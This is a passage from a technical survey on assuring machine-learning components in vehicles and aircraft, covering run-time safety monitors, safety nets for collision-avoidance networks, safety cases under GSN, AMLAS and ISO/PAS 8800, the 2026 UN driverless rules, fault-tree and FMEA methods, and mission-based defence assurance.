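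The model also shows whether the safeguard is separate from the learned component. If the monitor's `distance` came from the learned detector, the protection would be worthless. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) treated the system as a graph in which faults spread along the links, and used it to work out which connections from learned parts to a safety layer are acceptable. A safety layer that guards an obstacle detector may use a learned lane detector, because neither detector depends on the other, but it may not use a learned stage that feeds the obstacle detector, because a fault in that stage could defeat both the detector and the safety layer. An engineer could check this in a SysML model by following the connections.

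For systems with many components, *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from its contract, instead of first combining the whole system into one large model.

### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

The standards organisation ASTM International turned this design into F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote with uncrewed aircraft in mind. The 2021 edition replaced one from 2017. It is still current, and the Japanese Standards Association lists it in an index of ASTM's 2026 annual book.

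The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with four other parts. An input manager checks incoming data, a safety monitor looks for misbehaviour, a switch selects one output, and a recovery function takes over when needed. Engineers must develop these four parts to the assurance level set by the safety assessment. ASTM recommends basing that level on the harm that a failure of the complex function could do.

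The system must never cross its predefined bounds, so the switch happens at a trigger threshold inside them, which leaves time for recovery. For the ground vehicle, the bound is 2 metres from an obstacle and the threshold is 17 metres. Crossing the threshold is a normal event, but crossing the bound means that the run-time assurance system has failed.

Designers also have to calculate the system's coverage, which is the set of operating conditions where the safeguards work:

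*D*(RTA) = (*D*(RF₁) ∪ *D*(RF₂) ∪ …) ∩ (*D*(M₁) ∪ *D*(M₂) ∪ …)

Here *D*(RF) is the set of conditions in which a recovery function can keep the system safe, and *D*(M) is the set in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour. If a vehicle's brakes are good enough only on dry ground and its monitor works only in daylight, the coverage is dry ground in daylight. A second monitor that works at night extends the coverage to dry ground at night, but not to wet ground. Operators may use the system only within this coverage, so the safeguard has its own operational design domain.

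Other rules require designers to measure every delay from sensor to completed recovery and to give the recovery function only data that the input manager has checked. Designers should also define an acceptable false-alarm rate and not use run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

A major attraction, which ASTM lists among the benefits, is that a manufacturer can upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The revalidation that Morikawa and Matsubara call for after retraining would take much less work if the safety argument relied on parts that had not changed, though the manufacturer would still need to retest the vehicle's usefulness.

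### Collins Aerospace's demonstrations

The avionics company Collins Aerospace built a complete example under a DARPA programme. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line, much as TaxiNet did. As safeguards, three monitors estimate the same distance in other ways. The preferred monitor uses GPS, the second detects the painted line in camera images with conventional edge detection, and the third adds up accelerations from an inertial sensor. A selector uses whichever estimate is currently most certain.

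The system can issue three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the network's current input resembles its training data, so that the aircraft can resume after a temporary intervention.

The team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and the aircraft stayed safe. The monitors also intervened when a network trained on afternoon images ran at noon. Cofer concludes that the architecture maintained safety despite defects in the network. The evidence comes from individual runs and does not include a failure rate for the monitors.

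The team used the system model for more purposes than in most of the examples so far. They described the architecture in AADL, a modelling language for embedded systems, and used a tool called AGREE to verify that the components' contracts fitted together. They generated the selector and the part that issues commands from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness. Another tool, Resolute, built the assurance case from the same model.

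Collins then applied the design to collision avoidance in flight, where an aircraft cannot stop. Boeing developed the learned planner. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes training it by reinforcement learning to steer around another aircraft and return to the original route. The planner succeeded in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Boeing tried it on a full-size Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021, but the team states that the failure rate is too high for the planner to work without a safety layer.

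*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) shows Collins's safeguard layer, in which a conventional planner and the learned one each produce a route. A monitor predicts where the other aircraft will go, checks whether each route stays well clear of it, and selects one. The tests included moving bad weather and an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical analysis of Boeing's network found that the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, a fault that a good average score could hide.

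A safety layer may also be unable to prevent some failures. Osipychev and colleagues found that in most of the simulated failures, the two aircraft had started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable, even with a better planner or a backup that took over at that point. The predictions also depend on how the other aircraft behaves, and Boeing's planner treated its course as fixed. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) proved similar networks safe under limits on how aircraft move, but found potentially unsafe encounters when those limits were relaxed.

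### A safety net for a known table

The collision-avoidance networks VCAS and HCAS allow a stronger safeguard, because the lookup tables they compress already contain the correct answers. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, ran each trained network on every entry in its table, about 2.2 million for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS. Wherever the network gave the wrong advice, they stored the correct advice in a small table, the safety net. In flight, the system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Because the developers already have a list of the network's mistakes, the system doesn't need a monitor to estimate whether the network is wrong.

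In the best designs, the networks gave the right advice for at least 97 per cent of entries. With the safety net, the system agreed with the original table on every entry. It was also almost a thousand times smaller than the table for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. A less accurate network would be just as safe, but its safety net would need more memory.

The guarantee applies only to the points in the table. VCAS's table has 65 values of relative altitude across 16,000 feet, an average spacing of 250 feet, and real aircraft can be at altitudes between these values. An earlier study of the same idea verified whole regions instead of points, but only for one moment in the encounter and fixed aircraft speeds. The VCAS table also stops at 40 seconds before loss of separation and 8,000 feet of relative altitude. The operational design domain that Werner and colleagues wrote for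 VCAS extends to 60 seconds and 10,000 feet, so the table has no entries for some encounters that the domain permits.

No such table exists for a camera, so the ground vehicle needs a monitor that can recognise a failure as it happens, and such a monitor will sometimes miss one.

### A monitor that misses one failure in ten

Suppose the vehicle's monitor is a conventional program that looks for movement in the camera images. In tests it misses one detector failure in ten. In the earlier example with occasional backlight, the detector alone failed in 5,905 of every million encounters. If the monitor's misses are independent of the conditions that make the detector fail, the vehicle with the monitor fails in about 590 per million.

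But nearly all of those 5,905 failures happen in glare, and the monitor uses the same camera. What matters is how often it misses a failure in glare:

| Detector failures in glare that the monitor misses | Vehicle failures per million encounters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 590 | Tenfold |
| 50% | 2,952 | Twofold |
| 90% | 5,314 | 1.1-fold |
| 100% | 5,905 | None |

If glare blinds the monitor completely, adding it achieves almost nothing, yet it could still have passed its tests. Suppose the testers switched the detector off at random, so that 1 per cent of the simulated failures happened in glare. A monitor that missed all of those and 9.1 per cent of the others would miss 10 per cent overall. Engineers can safely multiply the detector's failure rate by the one-in-ten figure only if that figure comes from failures the detector really has, in the conditions where it has them.

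In the published demonstrations, Bansal's team and Collins both created failures on purpose. These failures show that the switch works, but they are poor evidence of how often the monitor and the learned component will fail together. Glare should not affect Collins's GPS and inertial monitors, but it may affect the edge-detection monitor.

### When nobody saw the object

Cofer's 2020 presentation raises the main difficulty with this approach, which is building monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. Engineers can do this for taxiing because GPS also gives the aircraft's position. But no database contains the position of a person who has just stepped onto the track, and if a simple program could reliably find that person in an image, the vehicle would not need a learned detector.

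Checking the detector's output for consistency helps only with some errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts a method GPS receivers use to test whether their signals agree. This works for a runway because it has several known features that should all imply the same camera position. The same check would not reveal that a detector had missed a person, because a missed person produces no measurements to compare.

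A better reply is to use a second type of sensor for an easier task. Bansal and colleagues' safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect whether anything is in the way, without identifying it. Because of the geometry, the layer is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of 0.01 and 0.2 metres, the guarantee covers an obstacle 17 metres away only if it is at least 37 centimetres tall. That includes someone standing on the track but perhaps not someone lying on it. At 52 metres the minimum height is 72 centimetres, so the guarantee also limits how fast the vehicle may drive.

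The team tested the safety layer in a driving simulator by making the learned driving system ignore a parked obstacle in its lane. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and had no collisions in ten runs with it. The guarantee assumes that no sensor fails and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a person crossing the track.

### The price of false alarms

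In a second test, Bansal and colleagues put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The car with the basic lidar safety layer finished its route in one run out of ten, because the safety layer braked to a stop in the others. When the safety layer could also use the learned lane detector, it often eased off the throttle instead, and the car finished seven runs. Finishing the route took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 without a safety layer. The improvement depends on correct lane detection, which the team assumes.

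Even a low false-alarm rate can cause frequent stops. If the ground vehicle's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, it will stop the vehicle 3.6 times an hour. Operators might then switch the monitor off. The engineers could require several alarms in a row, but each extra check adds a tenth of a second to the delay, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels another metre in that time.

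Replanning before the backup has to act can reduce needless stops. In a different simulator, Bansal and colleagues passed the obstacle's position to a planner that could use it, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard is an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether an input differs too much from the training data for the learned component to be reliable. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, calls this kind of check an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. The detector might recognise glare, but it would not find the person the learned component missed.

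The network's own confidence is a poor substitute for a conventional check. DiBona and Merrifield of the weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin illustrate this in *A Systems Approach for Governable & Sustainable AI* (2025) with two images that a target-recognition system labels with the same confidence, 0.85. A conventional check of image quality, such as brightness, scores one image 0.95 and the other 0.35, so the software can flag the second result as unreliable. They propose using test results to decide which conditions such checks should look for in the field, and using the system model to keep the checks consistent with the testing.

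The choice of fallback also matters. SMIRK's anomaly detector reduced false alarms but made the system miss pedestrians within 50 metres about 18 times as often, partly because SMIRK does not brake when it rejects an image. If the ground vehicle instead slowed down for unfamiliar images, wrongly rejecting an image of a person would delay the vehicle rather than endanger that person, though frequent rejections would still make the vehicle useless.

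### Systems that cannot stop

That remedy works because a slow or stationary ground vehicle is usually safe. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, so its backup must keep it flying, perhaps with the same damaged sensors that triggered the switch to the backup. ASTM allows a recovery function to preserve some of the aircraft's capabilities instead of shutting it down, but this makes the backup more complex and harder to verify.

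Sometimes a safe fallback is available only for a limited time. A learned system that lands an aircraft by camera can abandon the approach and climb away if a monitor detects that the system's estimates are unreliable. If fog then covers every airport within range, the aircraft will eventually have to land using whatever guidance it has left.

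## Automotive safety cases for learned components

A safety case is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, about whether a system's risk is acceptable. Landing an aircraft in fog with partial guidance is risky, for example, and neither a monitor nor an error rate is enough to determine whether that risk is acceptable. People have to weigh the tests, the safeguards and the remaining gaps, and then defend their conclusion.

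Safety cases are useful for learned components because they let engineers argue that a component is safe even when they cannot specify its behavior. For example, engineers can claim that a detector finds people reliably enough for the vehicle to brake, and support the claim with evidence about the detector's data, training, tests and safeguards. Several automotive standards now take this approach, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum made it the basis of the first global rules for driverless vehicles.

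### Drawing the argument

Engineers often draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of symbols that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Its main elements are:

- A goal, which is a claim, such as "the backup brake stops the vehicle within 10 metres".
- A strategy, which explains how the engineers split a goal into smaller goals.
- A solution, which points to the evidence for a goal, such as a test report.
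- Notes on context, assumptions and justifications, which state where a goal applies, what the engineers take for granted and why they argued as they did.

Engineers start with one broad goal and keep splitting it until they reach goals that evidence can support directly. They mark any goal that still lacks support as undeveloped.

The outline below gives the top three layers of a safety case for the uncrewed ground vehicle, with the monitor and backup brake from the previous section. Lower layers would contain the evidence.

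```
G1  The vehicle poses no unreasonable risk to people on the track
    Context: dry track, at least 1,000 lux, speed up to 10 m/s
    Strategy: argue over every way the vehicle could hit someone

    G2  The detector reports people early enough to brake
        G2.1  The detection requirement follows from the braking distance
        G2.2  The training and test images cover the stated conditions
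        G2.3  Tests show that the detector meets its requirement
        G2.4  The detector works equally well on the vehicle's computer

    G3  If the detector misses a person, the backup stops the vehicle
        G3.1  The monitor selects the backup at 17 metres
        G3.2  The backup stops the vehicle within 10 metres
        G3.3  Conditions that blind the detector do not blind the monitor

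    G4  The vehicle operates only in the stated conditions
        G4.1  It recognises poor light, wet ground and excess speed
        G4.2  It stops safely when it recognises them

    G5  Hardware and software faults do not prevent braking
        (undeveloped)
```

G3.3 shows why it helps to write the argument down. In the previous section's example, the monitor made the vehicle much safer only if glare did not blind the monitor too. That condition is easy to overlook in a test report, but in the outline it is a claim that needs its own evidence. A reviewer can also look for missing claims. For instance, a lidar monitor may not detect someone lying on the track, and none of the three goals under G3 covers this.

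### Connecting claims to the system model

A safety case becomes misleading if engineers change the design without updating the argument. OMG, the consortium behind SysML, maintains two specifications that help engineers keep the argument consistent with the design.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a machine-readable format for arguments. It covers claims, the links between them, the evidence and the terms the claims use, so engineers can move a safety case from one tool to another. They can also record a claim's status, such as assumed, needing support or defeated.

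The Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) extends SysML version 1 with elements for fault trees, several methods of hazard analysis, the concepts of ISO 26262, and GSN. An engineer can therefore put a GSN goal in the same model as the part it concerns and link the two. Vanderbilt's toolchain and Collins Aerospace's Resolute, described in earlier sections, made similar links with their own languages.

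In SysML version 2, with invented names, the link for G2.3 could be as simple as this:

```
requirement def Claim;
requirement g2_3 : Claim {
    doc /* Tests show that the detector meets its requirement. */
}
dependency from g2_3 to detector, reportPerson, detectorTest;
```

The last line ties the claim to a part, a requirement and a test. When a reviewer accepts the claim, a tool can store the current version of each. If one of them later changes, the tool flags the claim and every goal above it for another review. The table gives examples for the ground vehicle.

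| Change in the system model | Claims to review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the detector | G2.3, G2.4 | The tests used the old weights |
| Top speed raised from 10 to 12 m/s | G2.1, G3.1, G3.2 | Braking now takes 14.4 metres instead of 10, so the monitor must switch at 22.4 metres instead of 17 |
| New camera | G2.2, G2.3, G2.4, G3.3 | The old images may not resemble what the new camera delivers, and glare may affect it differently |

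Engineers still have to check whether a flagged claim has become false. Flags also depend on recorded links, so if nobody linked G3.3 to the camera, engineers could replace the camera without anyone reconsidering glare.

Automotive standards are less strict about traceability than ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the general standard for systems engineering, which requires traceability documents for every process it defines. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (Nolte and Maurer, 2025) compares the standards. ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding architecture. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, calls traceability "desirable" but has no specific requirement for it.

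Nolte and Maurer also found that people who do not speak the same technical language have trouble sharing a model. To address this, they propose a SysML profile for automated driving. They organise the field's concepts, such as pedestrian, scene and scenario, into an ontology, or structured vocabulary, then derive a stereotype from each concept and keep a trace link back to it. A safety engineer and a machine-learning developer who both use the `Pedestrian` stereotype can look up the same definition. Nolte and Maurer call the profile a first step and concede that modelling can make a design consistent but cannot ensure it is complete.

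Their comparison exposes a weakness in the top-level claim of many safety cases. ISO 21448 requires criteria for acceptable risk but does not mention the needs of the people affected, and Nolte and Maurer argue that nobody can define such criteria properly without studying those needs. In the ground vehicle's case, G1 depends on the word "unreasonable", which people who walk along the track may interpret differently from people waiting for supplies.

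### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN is only a notation, so engineers still have to decide what to claim about a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for doing so. Each of the method's six stages comes with an argument pattern, which is a GSN fragment with blanks for the details of a particular component, and a list of the documents that fill those blanks. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS to write the safety case for its simulated braking system.

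The York group illustrates the stages with a detector for stop signs. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, develops the same illustration in more detail. In outline, the stages are:

1. **Set the scope.** Engineers give the component its share of the vehicle's safety requirements, in terms that would suit any technology. They decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles and divide by the number of signs it will pass. If it may miss one and passes 50, for instance, it may miss 2 per cent of signs. From the camera's frame rate and the braking distance they then derive requirements on the detector. It must detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
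2. **Translate the requirements for machine learning.** The three requirements become one score, mean average precision, which combines missed signs, false detections and how well each box fits its sign. It must be at least 0.90. It must also stay there across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.
3. **Justify the data.** The data have to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. Developers keep three separate sets, for training, for their own tests and for final verification.
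4. **Train and choose a model.** Developers train many candidates, discard those that miss the requirements and choose the best compromise between missed signs and false ones. They record their reasons in a log.
5. **Verify the model.** People who took no part in development assemble the verification images, including difficult combinations such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. They also look for the point of failure. In the illustration, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 until the simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale, and engineers then have to show that the vehicle will not normally meet thicker fog.
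6. **Check the deployed component.** Engineers repeat the tests on the vehicle's own computer. They also record what they assumed about the hardware and surroundings, and how they will monitor those assumptions after release.

The stages are iterative. If verification fails in fog, the team may go back to the second stage to change the requirement or to the third to collect more foggy images.

Hawkins's account of the data shows how much judgement goes into one of these claims. The detector is for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use and argue that the two cameras perform comparably. They merge rare signs warning of particular animals into a single class. They have too few images of heavy rain, so they make artificial ones.

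The most demanding requirement is that the data represent every viable combination of conditions. Hawkins's list has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole dataset contains. Some combinations are impossible, but one image of each of the others would still be weak evidence. A claim that the data are complete therefore has to depend on an argument about which combinations matter.

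Other teams have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts, advice on treating sepsis and the diagnosis of prostate cancer. A safety argument finished before release can miss hazards that appear only in use, as happened with the cancer system. In clinical use, the software sometimes correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard nobody had identified during design. The team then had to reopen the hazard analysis on which the first stage of AMLAS depends.

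Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that their account is mainly conceptual and that they are still evaluating AMLAS in case studies. They list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the properties that data should have. AMLAS covers only the component, so engineers need a separate method for the safety case of the whole vehicle.

### What each automotive document requires

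Suppose the ground vehicle fails to brake for someone. If a broken wire cut off the camera, the cause is a fault, the subject of ISO 26262. If every part worked as designed but glare hid the person, the cause is what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency, a weakness that shows up under certain triggering conditions. If the detector was weak in glare because its developers had trained it on too few such images, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the work that went wrong. (A military vehicle on a supply track is outside the scope of most of these documents, but its engineers can use the same distinctions.)

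| Document | What it requires of learned parts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Protection against faults, with software traced to requirements, but nothing specific to learning | The 2018 edition is current, and a third is in preparation |
| ISO 21448 | A search for weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them | First full edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data, design, tests and an assurance argument for the AI part | Published in December 2024 as a provisional type of document, which ISO must eventually convert or withdraw |
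| UL 4600 | A safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, covering a long list of topics that include machine learning | Third edition, 2023 |
| UN rules on automated driving | A safety case for the driving system, whatever technology it uses | Adopted in June 2026 |

ISO/PAS 8800 is the most useful to someone modelling a learned component because it adds traceability links that the older standards lack. According to Hawkins, developers must trace each AI safety requirement either to something the vehicle needs or to a known weakness of the component, and must trace the data requirements to the AI safety requirements. A team following this rule would have had to deal with the two SMIRK detector requirements that had no matching data requirement. If the component meets a requirement only in some conditions, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle, so that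 the vehicle can compensate.

UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL, lists topics and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not set a level of safety or prescribe a method, so a company can comply with any reasonable argument. If the company leaves out a listed topic, it has to explain why.

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the UN rules as two texts with closely matched technical content. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains how their legal force differs. Places that apply the UN Regulation, such as the European Union and Japan, are bound by it and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template that each country in a wider group, including the United States and China, can choose to write into its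 own law. An October submission by NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, identifies the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26.

Under both, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It must also monitor its vehicles in service. A Japanese official, cited by the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, explained that the drafts relied more on these measures than on strict test methods with pass-or-fail criteria.

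Global rules for self-driving cars take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Manufacturers will need to know what evidence regulators consider adequate, and the forum's parent body scheduled a draft guide for a meeting in September 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). China has also published a mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

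Gardner (2026) points out in *UN automated driving regulation* that the rules are technology-neutral. A manufacturer will therefore need something like AMLAS or ISO/PAS 8800 to build the part of the argument that concerns a learned component. A separate document on AI in regulated vehicle systems is more specific about retraining. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, such systems do not keep learning on the road, and retraining produces a new version that developers must validate and assess again before distributing it. This agrees with Morikawa and Matsubara's conclusion in the first section.

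The UN rules also make "unreasonable risk" more definite by requiring the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Testing alone can hardly show this. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the earlier rule of 3/*p* a manufacturer would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its vehicles do better. That death rate includes crashes by careless and drunk drivers, so matching a careful driver is a harder standard. The manufacturer therefore has to combine smaller pieces of evidence in an argument.

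In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven families, and supply templates for combining them. One of their patterns is for showing that a system adds no risk compared with whatever it replaces, when there are no agreed correct answers to test against. They warn that such comparisons are weaker reasoning, because often nobody has formally certified the baseline. That applies to human drivers, since no standard defines how often a careful driver misses a pedestrian in glare. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates government tenders, so the method's usefulness for vehicles is still untested.

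### Finding the ways a vehicle can fail

The strategy under G1 is to address every way the vehicle could hit someone, so the argument fails if the engineers' list of ways is incomplete. Safety engineers traditionally make such lists with fault trees. Fault trees deal with broken parts, so they have no natural place for glare, which can cause a collision without any part breaking.

Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes an extension of fault trees that Siemens tried on a toy rover. Besides ordinary faults, the trees can contain "deficiencies", each of which pairs a weakness with the condition that triggers it. Every component in the system model has its own small tree, and the trees connect where the components do. The rover measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a camera and a neural network, and combines the two to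 decide when to brake. The team built the trees in Capella, the modelling tool that Confiance.ai used, and analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop.

The analysis searches for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the hazard. The ground vehicle shows what they can reveal. Let *D* be a fault in the detector, *M* a fault in the monitor and *G* glare. The vehicle fails to brake if both protections fail. If glare can defeat either of them, this happens when

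(*D* or *G*) and (*M* or *G*) = *G* or (*D* and *M*)

Glare alone is a cut set, although the design appears to need two failures. If the monitor uses lidar that glare doesn't affect, the expression becomes (*D* or *G*) and *M*, and every cut set has two members. An engineer would learn this without knowing any probabilities, provided that both trees listed glare as the same cause.

Zeller reports that the cut sets showed where safeguards were missing, and that the shared model helped system engineers and safety experts talk to each other and kept the safety analysis consistent with the design. These lessons come from the team's own experience with one toy vehicle, without a comparison group. The method could not yet attach probabilities to deficiencies, so engineers could not use it to determine whether glare mattered more than a faulty sensor. Zeller also found it very hard to identify the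 hazards of a system that operates in open surroundings.

A second method is to look for mistakes in how developers make the component. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) adapted failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which manufacturers have long used to check production processes. The team, led by engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, divided the development of a learned component into 11 steps. For each step, a worksheet lists what could go wrong, why, and which known practices reduce the risk. For the ground vehicle, labellers might skip people half hidden behind crates, so the detector learns to ignore them. The worksheet could list this mistake and recommend that a second person check a sample of the labels.

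In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe how the method changed once people used it, with examples from autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards of the whole system, and a step for constructing the correct answers or rewards that the component learns from. Both additions concern what the component is supposed to do, and without them a team could carry out every later step well and still build a detector for the wrong task.

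Schmitt and colleagues also had to rewrite the rating scales. FMEA users rate each failure by its severity, how often it occurs and how likely they are to detect it. "How often" needs a new definition because developers may assemble a training set only once, whereas a factory can count how often a machine drills a hole in the wrong place. Schmitt and colleagues matched the worksheets to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and UL 4600, so a team can use the same analysis as evidence in its safety case.

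### Confirmation bias

A long-standing criticism of safety cases is that their purpose biases the people who write them. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. In hazard analysis, engineers instead look for ways the system could kill someone.

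The best-known evidence comes from a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft with no learned components, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. It also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. These findings support both Leveson's charge and the value of a safety case done well. One accident cannot show how common the problem is, and researchers have run few controlled experiments on whether safety cases make engineers or reviewers less critical.

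The stop-sign illustration shows how a plausible argument can conceal a gap. The engineers need to show that any detector with a score of at least 0.90 also places signs within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues and Hawkins both propose to show that a box bad enough to violate the score also violates the distance limit. That would show only the converse, that accurate positions guarantee a good score. A good score doesn't guarantee accurate positions, because it depends on how well boxes overlap in the image, and for a distant sign an error of a few pixels can amount to several metres. The mistake is harmless in an illustration, but a reader who already believes that the detector is safe could easily approve the same reasoning in a real safety case.

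The requirement to detect stop signs in 95 per cent of frames has a similar gap. If engineers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could pass even if it detected 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never detected the twentieth.

The main proposed remedy is to record counter-arguments in the safety case itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, which Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, includes templates for "argument defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. The current edition of GSN has symbols for such challenges, and engineers can record them in SACM too. The team has to answer each one, change the design or admit that the doubt remains. For the ground vehicle, the list might begin like this:

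| Claim | Counter-argument | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| G2.2 The images cover the stated conditions | The pictures of low sun are artificial and may not resemble real glare | Similar error rates on real and artificial images of low sun |
| G2.3 The detector meets its requirement | The average miss rate hides failures against the light | A separate miss rate for each lighting condition |
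| G3.3 Glare does not blind the monitor | The testers caused detector failures at random, so few of them happened in glare | Tests of the monitor on failures that glare really caused |

A second remedy is independent review. UL 4600 requires it, and the UN rules give the authorities a safety case to examine. But the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, who Haddon-Cave found had approved the work without properly checking it. Reviewers need a lot of time and expertise to challenge a safety case with hundreds of claims.

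Recorded counter-arguments make a reviewer's work easier, but their benefit is also largely unmeasured. If the people who write the safety case also choose the objections, they may choose ones they can answer. It makes more sense for people who gain nothing from approval to choose the objections, starting from the cut sets and failure worksheets, which already list ways the vehicle could hit someone.

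## Defence assurance cases tied to the mission

Carmakers have to show that a vehicle is safe on any trip within its stated conditions, whereas military engineers more often argue that it is safe for a particular mission. A detector that misses one person in 2,000 might be good enough for an uncrewed supply vehicle on a nearly empty track, but far too unreliable for the same vehicle in a crowded market. Defence guidance therefore increasingly has engineers start from the mission and work down to the learned component.

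Tying the assurance case to the mission gives engineers a reason for each error limit, which many detector requirements lack. However, a valuable mission can also make an unsafe component look acceptable.

### Modelling a mission

Mission engineering is the US military's name for analysing and designing a whole mission, with all its people and systems, to reach a desired outcome. The Department of Defense's *Mission Architecture Style Guide* (2025) explains how to model a mission. Its examples use UAFML, a language that extends SysML to organisations and groups of systems. Engineers can therefore connect a step in a mission to a part in an ordinary system model.

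The guide's main example is a helicopter raid at the start of the 1991 Gulf War. Task Force Normandy had to blind part of Iraq's air defences so that other aircraft could fly through the gap. The modellers describe the raid with two diagrams. A *mission thread* shows the tasks in order, without naming who or what performs them. The modellers take these tasks from military doctrine where possible. A *mission engineering thread* then assigns the tasks to actual units and equipment, such as AH-64 helicopters.

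Modellers attach measures at three levels. Measures of success show whether the mission achieved its objective, measures of effectiveness show whether the tasks are the right ones, and measures of performance show whether each system did its task to standard. Many of these measures come from a standard list of military tasks, which does not include pass marks. According to the guide, the pass marks depend on the scenario and its conditions, so the same measure can have one pass mark in a desert and another in a city.

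Modellers also compare the planned mission with variations. An "alternative" adds new technology, such as an aircraft that relays messages, while an "excursion" changes the circumstances. The guide's excursion is a sandstorm, in which one group of helicopters drops light sticks to mark calibration points for another. Excursions matter a lot for learned components because a sandstorm can change a detector's error rate as well as the plan.

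The guide warns that too much detail in a mission thread can fix the design too early. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) similarly states that using AI is a design choice and should not be a requirement. The thread for a supply mission should therefore contain "avoid people on the track", a requirement that a human driver could also meet, and not "detect people with a neural network".

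### One claim about outcomes and risks

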